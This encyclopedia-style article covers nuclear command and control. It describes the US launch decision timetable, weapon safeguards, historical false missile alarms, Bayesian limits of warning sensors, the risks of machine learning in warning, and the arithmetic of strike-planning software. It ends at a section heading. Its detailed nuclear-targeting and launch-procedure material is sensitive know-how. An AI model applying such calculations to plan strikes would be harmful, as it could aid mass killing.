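# Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Nuclear Security

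## How nuclear forces are commanded and where algorithms enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack, decide what to do, and send orders to nuclear forces. Nine states hold nuclear weapons. The American command system has used computers since the 1950s. Militaries are now adding machine learning, in which programs are built by fitting them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. Officials and researchers also debate what role to give large language models (LLMs), machine-learning systems trained on text that produce text, including advice and plans.

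"Nuclear security" has two meanings. Broadly, it means security from nuclear war, which a command system serves by deterring attack and preventing launches that no leader ordered. Strictly, it means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and unauthorized access involving nuclear material and facilities. The meanings overlap for the weapons themselves, and the Pentagon counts preventing theft and loss of control among the purposes of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

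The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports an estimated 250 separate ground, air and space systems, and a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernize them from 2025 through 2034. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork that grew over decades. It includes warning sensors, command posts, communication links and the forces that carry the weapons.

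### From detection to launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule such an order, according to the Congressional Research Service.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs the path of such an order minute by minute, for the case of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from Russia. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American Minuteman ICBMs, produced the following unofficial timetable.

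| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Minutes after enemy launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Heat of the missile's exhaust; later, radar echoes | Detection data for the warning centres | 1 (satellites); 10–15 (radars) |
| Assessment | Detection data | A first confidence rating: none, medium or high | By 4 |
| Conference | A medium or high rating | A briefing for the president on the threat and the options | 4–10 |
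| Choice of option | The briefing, updated predictions of impact, any advice | The president's decision | 10–17 |
| Authentication | The president's personal codes | Proof of identity | 17–17.5 |
| Transmission | The authenticated decision | A coded launch order | 18–20 |
| Execution | The order, and codes that the crews hold | ICBMs leaving their silos | 20–27 |

Russian warheads begin to land between minutes 27 and 30. The last American ICBMs therefore launch about when the first silos come under attack.

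The satellites detect the missile's hot plume during the four to seven minutes its engines burn. Warning teams at the North American Aerospace Defense Command and at Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, then rate the threat. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study required by Congress, describes three checks at this stage to catch false alarms, of which there have been several. Analysts weigh the data against the international situation. Two kinds of sensor based on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, must both register the event. A conference then pools any other information. But if Blair's timings are right, the call to the president begins on the basis of satellite data, and ground radars confirm the attack only while the president is deliberating.

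The conference is a voice or video call. About a dozen senior officials and commanders should join it, but Blair reports that some fail to do so in time, even in exercises. Those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Outsiders cannot be sure who gives the briefing. Blair's 2019 timetable assigns it to the head of Strategic Command, but *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020), published a few months later, assigns it to the duty officer in the Pentagon's war room, a one-star general or a colonel.

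A military aide carries the emergency satchel, or "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans from which the president can choose. If time allows, the president can ask Strategic Command for a different plan. Estimates of the time available vary. Blair estimated roughly six minutes, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best after subtracting the time warning crews need to rule out a false alarm and the time launch crews need.

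Chambers and colleagues argue that a president can go back and forth between assessing the situation and revising the options, and can decline to fire at all, so the process is not a fixed sequence that ends in a launch. They also expect preplanned options to be used mainly when time is shortest, so their objection applies more to crises that last hours or days than to the thirty-minute case.

The codes on the president's identity card, known as the "biscuit", establish who is speaking but do not launch weapons. According to Blair, the codes that make an order valid have always stayed in military hands. The war room sends these codes directly to submarines, bombers and missile crews in a message about half the length of a tweet, along with the chosen option, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. If the Pentagon is destroyed, other command posts can take over, including the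 E-4B, a modified Boeing 747. Cortino and Murphy write that at least one of the four E-4Bs is in the air at all times, whereas Blair described the aircraft as standing alert on the ground, exposed to sudden attack.

Crews can launch nuclear missiles within minutes, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. In training, Blair and his crewmate could launch scores of missiles within one to two minutes of receiving the order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives launch times of two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine-launched missiles.

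A missile launched from a submarine near the American coast would arrive in about half the thirty minutes an ICBM takes, according to the Congressional Research Service, or in 10 to 15 minutes, according to Blair. On the timetable above, the president would still be deliberating when it landed. A cruise missile fired from coastal waters might give no warning before it exploded.

### First strike, launch under attack and second strike

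A first strike is a nuclear attack on an opponent who has not yet fired nuclear weapons. In its classic form, it is an attempt to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before they can be launched. Launch under attack means firing nuclear weapons after warning of an incoming strike but before the strike destroys them. A second strike is retaliation after absorbing a nuclear attack, and a state that can retaliate in this way has a second-strike capability.

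Many writers call launch under attack "launch on warning." *Launch Under Attack*, a critique in War on the Rocks, argues for the second term because no sensor can tell whether the warheads on an approaching missile are armed, so the president would be acting only on a warning. The option became practical for the United States in the early 1970s, when new satellites could detect a Soviet launch within a minute. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that planners wrote it into the American war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

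Chambers and colleagues want to keep the option of launching American ICBMs before an incoming attack can destroy them. They argue that a Russian planner has less reason to attempt a disarming strike if the missiles may already have left their silos and the president might respond within minutes with hundreds of weapons. Blair thought such haste too dangerous, since a president might fire on a false warning or answer a limited attack with a massive one. Both sides accept that submarines on patrol would survive, but they disagree about whether the communications network that has to reach them would. Blair expected it to collapse within minutes or at most hours of a first strike. Chambers and colleagues point to a communications "thin line" meant to keep working under nuclear attack, though they too urge the government to make the network more survivable. A president who trusts the network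 can wait for better information, but one who doesn't may feel compelled to give the launch order while it can still get through.

Official US policy allows a president to launch under attack or to absorb the strike first. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack and may "ride out" a strike.

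### The always/never requirement

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that an American nuclear weapon always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and never in any other circumstances. Military testers measure part of the "always" requirement as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every action needed to commit a weapon, a definition quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*.

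Several safeguards serve the "never" side. A permissive action link is a coded lock that blocks the arming or firing of a weapon until someone enters an authorized code. American weapons have carried such locks since the 1960s. The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone works with a weapon or its critical controls, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorized act by the other. The U.S. Air Force also lists personnel reliability programmes, which monitor the people who have access. Launch crews keep their keys and authentication codes in a safe and compare those codes with the ones in the incoming order.

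These devices can also block a valid order, because a loyal crew cannot use the weapon if the code does not arrive. In case the chain of command was severed, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorized senior officers in advance to order nuclear use if communications failed after a confirmed nuclear strike. (Kennedy issued no new instructions but left the existing ones in force.) The practice strengthened "always" but, according to Blair, weakened "never", because it spread the authorization and unlock codes through the military. He reports that President Clinton quietly ended the delegation in about 1993 without recalling the codes.

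A crew or a computer can check that an order carries the right codes, but cannot tell from the codes whether the president gave the order or whether the warning behind it was true. Adding more locks would not change this. Blair wrote that launch officers like himself would not have known whether an order came from the president or from someone else who held valid codes.

### Other nuclear-armed states

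Much less is public about the other command systems, and most accounts of them are based on doctrine statements, official remarks and outside analysis.

Russia's system most closely resembles the American one, with early-warning satellites and radars, land-based missiles on alert, and a president with the authority to launch. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly have their own communication terminals, but it is unclear whether the president needs their agreement. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating after the loss of its leadership.

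China's top party leadership controls the country's nuclear forces through the Central Military Commission. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it stored most warheads separately from their missiles. It has since built early-warning sensors and silos that would allow a faster response.

Britain deploys its nuclear weapons only on submarines. The prime minister authorizes their use and leaves handwritten instructions aboard each boat in case the government is destroyed. The crews can reportedly fire without a code from London. France deploys its weapons on submarines and aircraft, and the president authorizes their use.

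India and Pakistan each have a command authority under the prime minister. India's doctrine calls for using nuclear weapons only in retaliation, but reserves the option of using them in response to a chemical or biological attack. Pakistan keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first. Neither country has published a sequence of steps that an outsider could use to build a timetable like Blair's.

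### Types of automation and the place of the human

Four terms recur in discussions of algorithms in NC3. Three of them, fixed-rule automation, machine learning and language models, are techniques for building a program. The fourth, decision support, is the use of software to filter information, assess a situation or propose options while a person makes the choice. A decision-support tool may use any of the three techniques.

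In fixed-rule automation, programmers write the rules, and the same input always gives the same output. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) states that missile-warning systems use such rules to identify a launch and its trajectory before human operators validate the result. Security planners have favoured these programs because engineers can inspect and verify their logic. Fixed rules also suit the comparison of codes in a launch order, since the digits either match or do not.

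A machine-learning program learns its rules from examples. This helps where nobody can write the rules down, as in recognising a mobile launcher in a satellite photograph. But the program's performance depends on its training data, and there is almost no data from real nuclear attacks. Language models are also machine-learning programs, but they accept and produce ordinary prose, so one model can summarise an intelligence report, compare war plans or recommend a response. Engineers can list and test the few possible outputs of a narrower program, but they can't list all the advice a language model might write.

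Dumbacher, who worked on nuclear policy in government, writes that most current American upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning. She says the likely exceptions are planning systems, the integration of intelligence data, and early warning. In the chain above, these feed assessment and the choice of options, when the president learns what is happening and what the alternatives are.

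How much control a person keeps is a separate matter from the technique:

- With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the system acts without approval, and nobody is in a position to intervene.

The labels apply to single functions, and one command system can combine them. For example, satellites transmit detections without anyone approving each signal, while a launch requires the president and then the crews to act. The United States has pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing," the pledge covers the warning data and the list of options as well as the launch. But a person can be in the loop and still have little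 room for judgment. In Blair's account, launch on warning already turns people into "virtual automatons" who work through checklists under time pressure, and the procedures he described involve no machine learning.

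## Detecting an attack: sensors, probabilities and false alarms

Every later step in the launch timetable depends on the first, in which sensors and software tell a missile launch apart from everything else that is hot or moving. No state has attacked another with nuclear missiles, so every alarm to date has been false. Each time, warning crews have had a few minutes to work out that the alarm was false.

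### From signal to track

A track is a computed estimate of where an object has been, how fast it is moving and where it will come down. Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, gravity determines almost all of its remaining path, so a few accurate positions are enough to work out roughly where it came from and where it will land.

The first American radars built to detect a missile attack belonged to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with sites in Greenland, Alaska and England. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study by Ray, describes the method. In Greenland and Alaska, fixed antennas 400 feet wide sent out two flat fans of radio pulses, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. A computer used the missile's position, course and speed to estimate its trajectory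 and predict the point of impact to within 300 miles. A second type of radar could then follow the object continuously, which improved the prediction and reduced false alarms. The system gave at least 15 minutes' warning.

Infrared satellites detect missile launches by the heat of the rocket exhaust. The United States put its first operational one into orbit in 1971. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues estimate in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* that this gave perhaps 27 minutes' warning of missiles coming over the pole. The satellite's data processors compare the infrared signature of a hot spot with those from earlier launches. When the engines burn out, the plume disappears, and radars have to find the missile again as it comes over the horizon.

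Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a missile launch in infrared. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, describes the resulting trade-off: a detection threshold set too high may miss a launch, while one set too low gives crews too many irrelevant detections. The military chose sensitivity and accepted the extra work. In 1979 duty officers at the main command posts held 1,544 routine conference calls about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine calls and 69 about possible threats. Over the eighteen months, calls about possible threats averaged one about every four days.

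If the people on the first call could not rule out a threat, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference". The last stage, a "missile attack conference", would have brought in the president. Nobody had ever convened one.

Software now does much of the initial sorting of sensor data. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, the American system generates an alert automatically when the data pass a preset threshold, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path, but only if at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. This is hard to reconcile with Blair's timetable, in which the call to the president begins on satellite data alone. The two-sensor rule may govern how much confidence officers place in a warning rather than when they start making calls.

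Warning centres want the two sensors to work on different physical principles because sensors of the same kind tend to make the same errors. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can trigger a false alarm in an infrared detector, but the cloud will not produce a radar echo like a missile's. Two radars of the same design might both register the same harmless object as a missile.

### The main false alarms

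On 5 October 1960, the moon rose into the beams of the radar at Thule, Greenland, which had been in service for only days. The radar's computer classified the echoes as missiles and set off alarm level five, the highest, at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). Ray reports that the moon crossed the radar's lower fan of beams and took 20 minutes to reach the upper one. The computer never predicted where the supposed missiles would land, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Engineers then blocked lunar echoes from reaching the computer.

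Popular accounts are more dramatic. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says the radar reported dozens of incoming missiles. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the computer reported a 99.9 percent certainty of attack, and notes that some versions describe calm checking and others a sense of panic. The official histories support the calmer version, though the military wrote or commissioned both. The Air Force's 1957 requirement for the system included rejecting false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but according to Wright nobody had thought of the moon. Test equipment and vehicles passing near the antennas later produced unexpected false reports, and then satellites and their debris triggered both fans.

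**NORAD's test data, 1979.** On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and the computers automatically passed it on to other command centres. Unlike earlier false warnings, the simulated attack had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*).

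*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memorandum, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Brown wrote that within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and ICBMs, had noticed that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while satellites and radars that were working normally showed none. A threat assessment conference ruled the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. By then ten fighters were taking off or about to. The president's airborne command post also took off, without him.

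Three details remain in dispute:

- *The cause.* Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion: software under test on NORAD's computers had somehow crossed into the live display, and engineers could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer and had not received the money.
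- *The alert.* Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown was closer to the event, but he also had reason to reassure.
- *The telephone call.* Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning with news of 250 missiles and then 2,200, and that Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when word came that it was false. Gates had the story second-hand from Brzezinski. The hour fits another false alarm, in June 1980, at least as well.

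NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to prove that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In May and June 1980, a device that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, which investigators blamed on a faulty 46-cent chip.

Brown described the false alerts to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. The second began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, when SAC's display showed two missiles, then 200. Within two minutes, SAC had ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Pentagon's display stayed clear for twelve minutes and then showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed. The threat assessment conference closed after 32 minutes. The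 fault returned on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again during a 17-minute alert.

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers recognised the error within minutes because no sensor had detected anything, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because they received their data by another route, but its staff had no display of what they were sending to everyone else. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because convening the conference had already triggered its departure.

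The chip is the best explanation, though the evidence doesn't fit it perfectly. The 6 June alarm occurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, but Brown later told Carter that the suspect circuit would not fail again under test. NORAD stopped using the attack-message format for its line checks, added a display of outgoing messages and installed an error-detecting code.

In *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, the General Accounting Office (GAO) looked beyond the chip and blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the task. In 1985 GAO told Congress that fixing the chip problem and the test arrangements had cost over $16 million. It also found that year that false events were still occurring.

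Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. GAO thought the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true, since starting bomber engines is a much smaller step than launching a missile. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, asked what would have happened if the same fault had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation. Hart and Goldwater found that the crews had handled the false data well but seemed confused afterwards, and the senators doubted whether the crews could have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

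Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet infrared satellite system reported the launch of an American ICBM, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors within minutes that the alarm was false. He later said that he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that he had been only about half sure he was right. Soviet radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, detected nothing. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellite's detectors.

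The Soviet side has released nothing comparable to Brown's memoranda, so the story relies largely on the memories of Petrov and his commander. The main dispute is over how much depended on Petrov. He had no authority to launch, and Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that neither country would have considered a launch on data from a single system. The statement may describe the rules correctly, but it doesn't settle what Soviet leaders, who already feared an American first strike, would have done if their own control centre had confirmed the warning.

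On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. A Russian radar crew saw an object that resembled a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian radars with a high-altitude explosion ahead of a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crew. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The alert ended within minutes, when the track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Analysts disagree about whether Yeltsin really considered a nuclear launch or dramatised the episode afterwards.

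In 1995 the radar correctly measured a real rocket, which a perfect sensor would also have reported. The American system had a similar case on 15 March 1980, when Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. A perfect sensor would have reported that launch too, and the computed danger area for one of the missiles looked unusual enough to prompt a threat assessment conference.

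### How much an alarm proves

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, gives the chance that an alarm means an attack:

P(attack | alarm) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the prior, the chance of an attack on a given day before any alarm. The sensor's detection rate, d, is the chance that it detects an attack when there is one, and its false alarm rate, f, is the chance that it raises an alarm on a day without one.

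Suppose that p is 1 in a million, d is 99 percent and f is 1 in 10,000. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows the true value of p. When the sensor gives an alarm, the chance of an attack is only about 1 percent, even though the sensor misses just one attack in a hundred and gives a false alarm about once in 27 years. The chance is this low because, over 100 million days, the sensor would detect 99 of 100 attacks but also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

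| Situation | Real attacks giving this signal, per 100 million days | False signals | Chance that the signal means attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period, one sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Quiet period, two fully independent sensors agree | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Same, but 1% of false alarms strike both sensors | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| Quiet period, one sensor alarms and the other is silent | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
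| Crisis (prior of 1 in 1,000), one sensor | 99,000 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Crisis, one sensor alarms and the other is silent | 990 | 9,989 | 9% |

A second independent sensor is valuable because two unrelated false alarms almost never fall on the same day. The third row shows how easily this benefit is lost to a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables or misleads several supposedly independent safeguards at once. If only one false alarm in a hundred comes from such a fault, an alarm from both sensors is no more likely to be real than false. A third or fourth sensor exposed to the same fault would hardly help.

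In November 1979, the displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon suffered a common-cause failure. All of them were showing the same test data, so three screens were no better evidence of an attack than one. The satellites and radars, which had separate paths to the command posts, detected no missiles. The officers could conclude from this that the alarm was false only because they knew that those sensors were working. As the fourth row shows, the chance of attack falls by a factor of about a hundred when a working second sensor detects nothing.

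In a crisis, what an alarm means depends mostly on the prior, the probability of attack before the alarm sounds. If the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the same sensor means attack about 91 percent of the time. An officer who then insists on checking a second sensor is right to do so, because silence from it would lower the figure to 9 percent, but waiting for it takes minutes. The 91 percent also assumes that false alarms stay as rare as before and that the prior is right, and a crisis may upset both assumptions. Forces on both sides would be moving, testing and perhaps jamming, and if this made false alarms ten times as common, the figure would drop to about 50 percent. If leaders believe the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000, they will treat an alarm as near-proof, although it would mean attack only 9 percent of the time.

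A false alarm can also increase the other side's fears. After the June 1980 alerts, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces getting ready and respond in kind, setting off a chain reaction. One official replied that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

The illustrative false-alarm rate is lower than the historical record suggests. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences between the start of 1979 and the middle of 1980, or one every 137 days. At that false-alarm rate, with everything else unchanged, about one alarm in 7,400 would indicate a real attack. People get used to repeated false alarms. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" in November 1979, and Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one.

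### What machine learning could improve

A better program would lower f in the formula without lowering d, or reach the same confidence sooner. Agahi (2026) gives several examples in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the U.S. Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. Other programs could compare infrared signatures with those of past launches, or look for odd sensor readings that suggest an instrument is failing. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts miss. Saltini and colleagues expect combining data in this way, called "fusion", to reduce false positives and help confirm real threats faster.

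Warning systems were already comparing infrared signatures in 1980, using rules and thresholds set by engineers. A learned classifier can use many more features of the signal at once, which should help with the routine sorting behind those thousands of conference calls. There is plenty of data for this task because states often test missiles and sensors record the tests. In 1966 and 1967, an experimental American radio system detected 198 of 210 Soviet ICBM test launches, according to Wainstein and colleagues.

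The historical alarms are a harder test for machine learning. A program trained before October 1960 would have had no moon echoes to learn from, and once engineers knew about the moon, a fixed rule was enough. A fault detector might have caught the scrambled messages of 1980, but so might the ordinary error-detecting code that NORAD installed afterwards. In 1995 the missing information was in a letter that had gone astray. Agahi argues more generally that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military circumstances the program may not know about.

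The 1979 alarm is the most troubling case because the false data were a simulation of an attack. Nobody has recorded a real nuclear attack, so developers must use simulations to train a program to recognise one, and such a program would probably have rated the 1979 data as a very good match. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) records another error involving test data on 5 March 1980, when the system matched a simulated target as a real one during trials of a radar site that was not yet in service.

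Simulations also contain only what their designers thought of. A real attacker might use unfamiliar missiles, decoys or trajectories, or try to deceive the sensors, and nuclear explosions could disturb radar and infrared readings. Machine-learning programs often do badly on inputs unlike their training data, and they may give no sign of it. In 1983, the Soviet satellite system encountered an alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that its designers had not allowed for.

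The confidence a warning program reports can also mislead. A program is well calibrated if about 90 percent of the events it rates as 90 percent likely turn out to be real. Weather forecasters can check their calibration against thousands of days of weather, but there are no real attacks to check a warning program against. The mix of training examples can also distort the figure. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it reports an attack with 99.9 percent confidence. Even if the program is perfectly calibrated on those examples, that figure is right only if half of all events are attacks. If the prior probability of an attack is 1 in a million, the chance that this one is real is about 0.1 percent. An officer who sees "99.9 percent" on a screen and has only minutes to decide is unlikely to make that correction, especially given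 automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Fusing satellite and radar data in a single program before anyone sees either adds another risk, because an error in the program affects both. Officers would then believe they were in the table's 99 percent row when their situation was closer to the 49 percent row. Engineers can reduce this risk by showing each sensor's direct feed on a separate display beside the fused picture. That arrangement allowed crews to dismiss the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

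### Who gets the extra minutes

Better warning is valuable because it gives leaders time. The move from radars to satellites added about 12 minutes, and Wainstein and colleagues report that planners hoped the added information would help even more than the added time. They wanted to know the size of an attack, its source and its targets, and whether a single explosion was an accident or the first of many. In exercises in the 1960s, leaders had chosen among retaliatory strikes while knowing little more than that some number of warheads was on the way. A program that confirmed a track or exposed a faulty sensor two minutes sooner would also give leaders more time and better information.

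Leaders may, however, use earlier warning to adopt faster procedures rather than to deliberate longer. According to the National Security Archive, the ability to strike Soviet targets as rapidly as possible after warning was a lasting priority for American planners. Satellites promised more time for thought, but they also made launch under attack practical. Blair argued that older safeguards then weakened, including the practice of waiting for confirmation that an attack was under way. Today, according to Saltini and colleagues, Strategic Command values artificial intelligence partly because it promises quicker decisions.

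Bombers show how warning time can be useful without committing anyone to an attack. In the 1960s SAC kept half its force ready to take off within 15 minutes, the warning time that BMEWS provided, and could send the aircraft up on an ambiguous alarm and call them back. Missiles cannot be recalled after launch. An early warning that leads crews to start engines or move a command post does little harm if it turns out to be false, while the same warning attached to a missile launch plan could start a nuclear war. If a track is confirmed two minutes earlier, the president gains two minutes for checking only if planners do not also move the decision deadline two minutes earlier.

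## Planning and advice: decision-support tools from war plans to language models

If warning officers judge an attack to be real, the president turns to a book of prepared war plans. Planners write these plans long before any crisis, using software that calculates which weapons could destroy which targets, when the weapons would arrive and what damage they would do. The software is a decision-support tool, but the president sees only the options that planners selected with its help.

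### How strike-planning software works

The programs nuclear planners use are mostly secret, but the underlying mathematical problem, called weapon-target assignment, is standard. Planners start with a list of targets, a list of weapons, and an estimate of the chance that each weapon would destroy each target. The estimate depends on the weapon's reliability, accuracy and explosive power, and on how much blast the target can withstand.

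If one weapon has a chance p of destroying a target, and the weapons fail independently of one another, the chance that n weapons destroy it is:

P(destroyed) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 60 percent, two weapons give 84 percent, three give about 94 and four about 97, so each additional weapon adds less than the one before.

Planners also give each target a value, V. The program searches for the assignment that minimizes the expected total value of the surviving targets. If all the weapons are alike, that total is the sum of V × (1 − p)ⁿ over all targets, where n is the number of weapons assigned to each target.

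For example, a program might have two weapons to assign to two targets, A with a value of 10 and B with a value of 5. It assigns the first weapon to A, which removes 6 points of expected value. A second weapon on A would remove only 2.4 more, while one on B would remove 3, so the program assigns it to B. If the planners had valued B at 3, a weapon there would remove only 1.8 points, and the program would assign both weapons to A. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the result depends on the planners' judgment of how much B matters, and no test can show whether that judgment is right.

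There are ten billion ways to assign just ten different weapons to ten targets, so for a large arsenal, programs use shortcuts that find a good assignment without checking every one. The programs also have to schedule the attack. Flight times differ, so crews must launch at different moments for the warheads to land together. One nuclear explosion can also wreck another warhead on its way to a nearby target, an effect called fratricide, so planners have to space out the arrivals.

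The damage estimate depends on which effects the planners count. If they count blast but leave out fire and fallout, a plan will seem to need more weapons than it does and to kill fewer people than it would.

### How the list of options shapes the choice

Planners turn these calculations into "menus of options", a phrase from *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists' report on a workshop of 30 specialists and officials. Planners make much of the decision when they draw up the menu. Suppose they require a 95 percent chance of destroying every target, using the 60 percent weapons described above. Three weapons per target fall just short, so the program assigns four. The president never learns that a plan with a quarter fewer weapons would have done nearly as much damage.

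The wording of a briefing also matters. A briefer could describe the same hypothetical attack as "a limited strike on 40 missile silos" or as "a strike expected to kill two million people". The order of the options, a note that one is about to expire, or the lack of an option to wait may also influence a leader with six minutes to decide. How strongly these details would sway a president is uncertain. Participants in the workshop agreed that psychologists need to further study how people respond to different framings and patterns of options, with or without AI.

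### The American war plan

In 1960 the United States produced its first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which covered the nuclear forces of all the armed services. A new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff wrote it at the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), where it could use SAC's computers. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, also directed the planners. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes the plan as essentially a massive nuclear strike.

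According to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), the historian David Rosenberg found evidence that U.S. war planners wanted as much as a 97 percent assurance of destroying the first 200 aim points. If each weapon had a 60 percent chance of success, raising the requirement from 90 to 97 percent would take a fourth weapon for every aim point, or 200 more in all.

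The results alarmed people who read the plan. According to the National Security Archive, a Russian city the size of Nagasaki would have received three 80-kiloton weapons, together twelve times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Unredacted reports an estimate that American war plans would have killed 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.3 million in Poland. President Eisenhower reportedly said the plan frightened the devil out of him. Robert McNamara, the next defense secretary, objected to the "fantastic" levels of fallout.

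A president who objected to the war plan still had no alternative to choose. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen drafted a substitute for the plan's opening attack. A memorandum in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) describes his proposal as a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. It was still a first strike, and a smaller one might have been more tempting to order. But the proposal shows that the plan lacked an option that at least one official thought worth having.

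Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes how the second plan was made. The plan took effect in August 1962 and was in force during the Cuban missile crisis. A Joint Staff review of June 1964 still set a damage requirement of 95 percent for the top-priority nuclear targets, which kept it an "overkill" plan, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018). Better computers would only have met the same requirement more efficiently. Outsiders had little chance to question the requirement while the plan was secret. The first substantial release of the command's histories of the two plans came only in 2007, according to Burr's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007).

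### The Soviet model of the balance of power

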